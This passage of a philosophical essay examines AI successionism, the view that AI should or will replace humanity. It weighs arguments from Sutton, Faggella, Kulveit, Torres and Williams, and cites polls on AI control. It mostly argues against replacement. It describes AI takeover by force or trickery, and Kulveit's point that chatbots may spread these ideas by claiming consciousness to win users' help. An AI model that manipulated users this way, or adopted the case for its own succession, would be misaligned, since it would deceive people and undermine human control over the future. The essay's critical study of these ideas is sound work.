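Supporters of AI succession make at least three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. Some say succession would be good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and calls humans a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". In October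 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". His sentence doesn't specify what should happen to humans, but according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many people took it to mean that machines should replace us, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying.

Others say that succession is inevitable. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued this in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that either AI or augmented humans will succeed us, so humanity might survive in an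 altered form even if he is right. Each step of his argument could also be wrong. For example, intelligence helps people gain power, but the most intelligent people don't usually run countries.

An inevitable outcome can still be bad, as most people's deaths are. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who said that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other option. Sutton is more cheerful. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes him as saying that we guide our children until they become their own beings and that "AI will be no different". Hans Moravec made much the same comparison.

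The most modest claim is that succession would be acceptable under certain conditions. Christiano's good successor and the worthy successor, at least as Faggella defines it, are both versions of this claim. The claim is hard to dispute, because hardly anyone could object to a successor they would gladly prefer. For the same reason, it has almost no bearing on the AI that companies are building. Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that the likely forms are good.

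Setting conditions for a successor can also lead to one that doesn't replace humanity. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, Faggella interviews the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who proposes a whole civilization that AI has helped make wiser, instead of a single superior mind. Humans could presumably belong to that civilization.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The philosopher Peter Singer had made the word famous in the 1970s, arguing that giving less weight to an animal's pain because of its species is a prejudice like racism. Shiller similarly warns that attachment to our own existence leads to biases in favour of our own sex, race or species.

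Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, defends giving special weight to human beings. He argues that people who do this needn't think that humans matter to the universe, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter. They are expressing a human outlook, which is the only one they have. He also denies that this works like racism, because racists usually support their preference with false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "she's a human being" is a reason to help someone that needs no such support.

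Williams imagines that wise and benevolent aliens arrive, study us and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve unless they remove us. Some humans might agree with the aliens on principle, and Williams thinks the only question left to ask those people is which side they are on. Shiller's case is similar, but it involves artificial beings instead of aliens and leaves the decision to humans.

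Savulescu, whose principle about choosing children Shiller borrows, criticizes Williams. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) treats Savulescu's attack as the most thorough and defends Williams's view that belonging to our species is morally relevant.

Asking people which side they are on isn't enough, because a white supremacist could ask the same thing during a race riot. The philosopher Ned Hettinger's teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice"*, make another good objection, that someone can say humans are not more important than other beings without speaking for the universe. That is a human judgment, just as Williams's is. Rejecting the cosmic point of view therefore doesn't settle who is right, and we still have to ask whether loyalty to humanity is a decent kind of loyalty.

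Family love is partial, yet nearly everyone approves of it. A mother favours her son because of their life together, and she needn't think he is better than other boys. It is fine for her to pay for his piano lessons and not a stranger's, but wrong to push a stranger's child out of a lifeboat to make room for him. A racist, by contrast, typically believes that other people are inferior and denies them things they have a right to.

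Attachment to humanity has something in common with both. Nobody shares a life with eight billion people, so this attachment can't rest on personal ties as a mother's love does. But declining to be replaced takes nothing from anyone, because artificial beings that nobody builds have no rights to violate. This defence is incomplete, since a preference can be wrong without violating anyone's rights. If someone hoped that everyone alive in 2200 would be white, the hope would be vile even if it came true only through people's free choices about having children. It would express contempt for people alive now and treat skin colour as if it greatly affected the value of a life.

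Hoping for human descendants needn't express contempt for anyone, at least while no conscious machines exist. Being human also shapes much of what a life is like, including how people are born, fall in love, raise children and grow old. Shiller would say that artificial beings could have all of this or something better, but people can reasonably want to keep what they have without thinking it is the best. Suppose economists showed that Iceland would have a larger and happier population if Icelanders stopped having children and left the island to Danes. Icelanders could refuse without thinking themselves superior to Danes, because they have a language and way of life they want to continue.

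Loyalty to humanity seems most like loyalty to a country or a culture, which rests on a shared history and has limits. It would be wrong for Icelanders to let a boatload of Danes drown to protect the Icelandic language. If conscious machines lived among us, loyalty to humans wouldn't justify enslaving them. After a century of work and friendship with humans, the machines might even belong to the group people felt loyal to. This loyalty gives humans a good reason not to die out, but it doesn't entitle them to keep the whole future for themselves.

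Shiller may find it hard to dismiss partiality toward humanity as bias, because he lists loyalty among the virtues the new beings could have. It would be odd if loyalty were a virtue in them but only a prejudice in us.

### Impartial reasons against replacement

Someone who feels no loyalty to humanity could still oppose replacement because the artificial beings might not be conscious. Suppose a human future is worth 100, and an artificial future is worth 150 if the artificial beings are conscious and nothing if they aren't. Replacement is better on average only if the chance that they are conscious is above two thirds. But if they would be so numerous that their future would be worth 1,500 if they were conscious, a 7% chance is enough. Someone willing to accept a 93% chance that nobody in the resulting world feels anything could therefore still favor replacement.

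That person still has reasons to wait. Research might show whether the machines are conscious. Keeping some humans would also reduce total well-being by only about 1% in the earlier example, and those humans could have descendants if the machines turned out to feel nothing.

*Unpicking Extinction*, an essay comparing views of human extinction, quotes effective accelerationists' claim that "zombie" forms of intelligence would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious ones. If so, conscious minds would win out without anyone planning it. But the claim assumes that consciousness helps a system to compete, which nobody has shown. The essay adds that AI systems might waste resources by fighting each other instead of building ever greater civilizations.

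Extinction is also irreversible, so the essay concludes that people should delay it by default to keep their options open. This argument is stronger against a sudden AI takeover than against Shiller's gradual replacement. If a population halved with each generation, people would have centuries to see whether the artificial beings were flourishing and could start having more children if they weren't.

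Kulveit gives two further reasons against replacement. Humans could become much wiser, both individually and as societies, so a decision to hand over the world should at least wait until they do. He also thinks succession would come about mainly through force or trickery, because most people want their children to inherit the future. Shiller rules out force, but a company racing to build superintelligence does so without everyone's consent. A reader of *Unpicking Extinction* similarly found it hard to regard anyone who would murder them as a worthy successor.

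### Why the belief might spread anyway

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but most of his essay is about why people might adopt it whether or not it is true. He expects ideas to spread when they relieve conflicts between people's other beliefs. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, but they want to think of themselves as good. People also find the prospect of becoming obsolete sad and the prospect of extinction frightening. They don't want to be on the wrong side of history, and they have learned to expect technology to improve life. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir resolves all of these conflicts and makes the people building it heroes.

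Such a story could draw on views people already hold. Some think that humans are cruel or have ruined the planet. Many admire the campaigns that extended moral concern to new groups, so "don't be speciesist" sounds to them like the next step. Kulveit adds that AI systems can spread these ideas themselves. A chatbot that claims to be conscious may get more help from users, though companies usually train their models to appear harmless.

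Kulveit's explanation doesn't show that successionism is false, and he doesn't say it does, since people can believe a true thing because it comforts them. His readers also pointed out that a similar explanation could account for belief in AI risk, which gives people the thrill of knowing a terrible secret. Kulveit's explanation fits the enthusiasm of AI researchers at Faggella's symposium better than it fits Moravec, who was calling robots our children in 1988, when they could barely cross a room. It is probably most useful as a warning. An AI developer who comes to believe that human extinction would be fine should check the argument more carefully than usual, because that conclusion is very convenient.

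### Torres's charge of pro-extinctionism

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the focus on successionists hides a much larger group. Successionists want to build new beings that replace us, while many other people in Silicon Valley want to become the new beings themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres counts both as pro-extinctionists because *Homo sapiens* would disappear either way. Torres applies the label to transhumanists, who want to use technology to transform the species, and to many longtermists, who think improving the far future is among the most important things people can do.

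Torres describes a two-step plan to create or become a posthuman species and then let it replace humanity. Some people accept the first step but reject the second, hoping that humans and posthumans will live side by side. Torres finds coexistence totally implausible because posthumans would have no use for us and would want the resources we were using.

The prediction may be right, but people who hope for coexistence could be reckless without being in favour of extinction. Torres's examples differ in how clearly they favour it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that people will have to merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that uploading might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a better example, since he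 once asked whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. But he is also one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, because he expects it to kill everyone.

The charge depends partly on what counts as extinction. If everyone freely uploaded their minds, Torres would say humanity had gone extinct, while Nick Bostrom would say it had survived and perhaps improved. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, rejects what he calls a "false symmetry" between transhumanism and antihumanism. Wanting to live for a thousand years seems very different from wanting people gone. But Torres is right that the two can have the same result, and that anyone who promises to save "humanity" should say whether this includes people who would rather stay as they are.

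### What the public and philosophers think

Polls suggest that most Americans don't want AI to take over, even in a pleasant future. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey that asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies would regard as successes. In the survey, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 58% said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

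These polls were about living under AI or dying because of it, not about a slow, voluntary replacement by happier beings. The closest evidence is a survey by Coleman and colleagues, in which fewer than one person in ten said human extinction within a century would be good. That survey didn't include replacement by Shiller's successors, and the answers might have been different if it had. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people's views on extinction may be relatively unstable, since small changes in wording can shift them a good deal and most people haven't thought much about the subject.

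Support for giving AI control seems to be far more common among people who work on AI. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community favours a handover, in which humans live on but AI directs the future. The figure is one observer's estimate rather than a poll result, and most supporters of a handover presumably don't want humans to die out. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports a handover.

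There seem to be no published figures for how many philosophers agree with Shiller. In 2021, Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* announced a survey by Torres with roughly 50 questions, some of them about a new posthuman species taking our place. Philosophers who took it found several questions hard to answer. One item stated that a world without humanity would be good, and a reader asked whether this meant better than nothing at all or better than a world with people in it. Another reader said that nobody could know enough about the future to answer many of the questions, and had chosen "neither agree nor disagree" for perhaps most of them.
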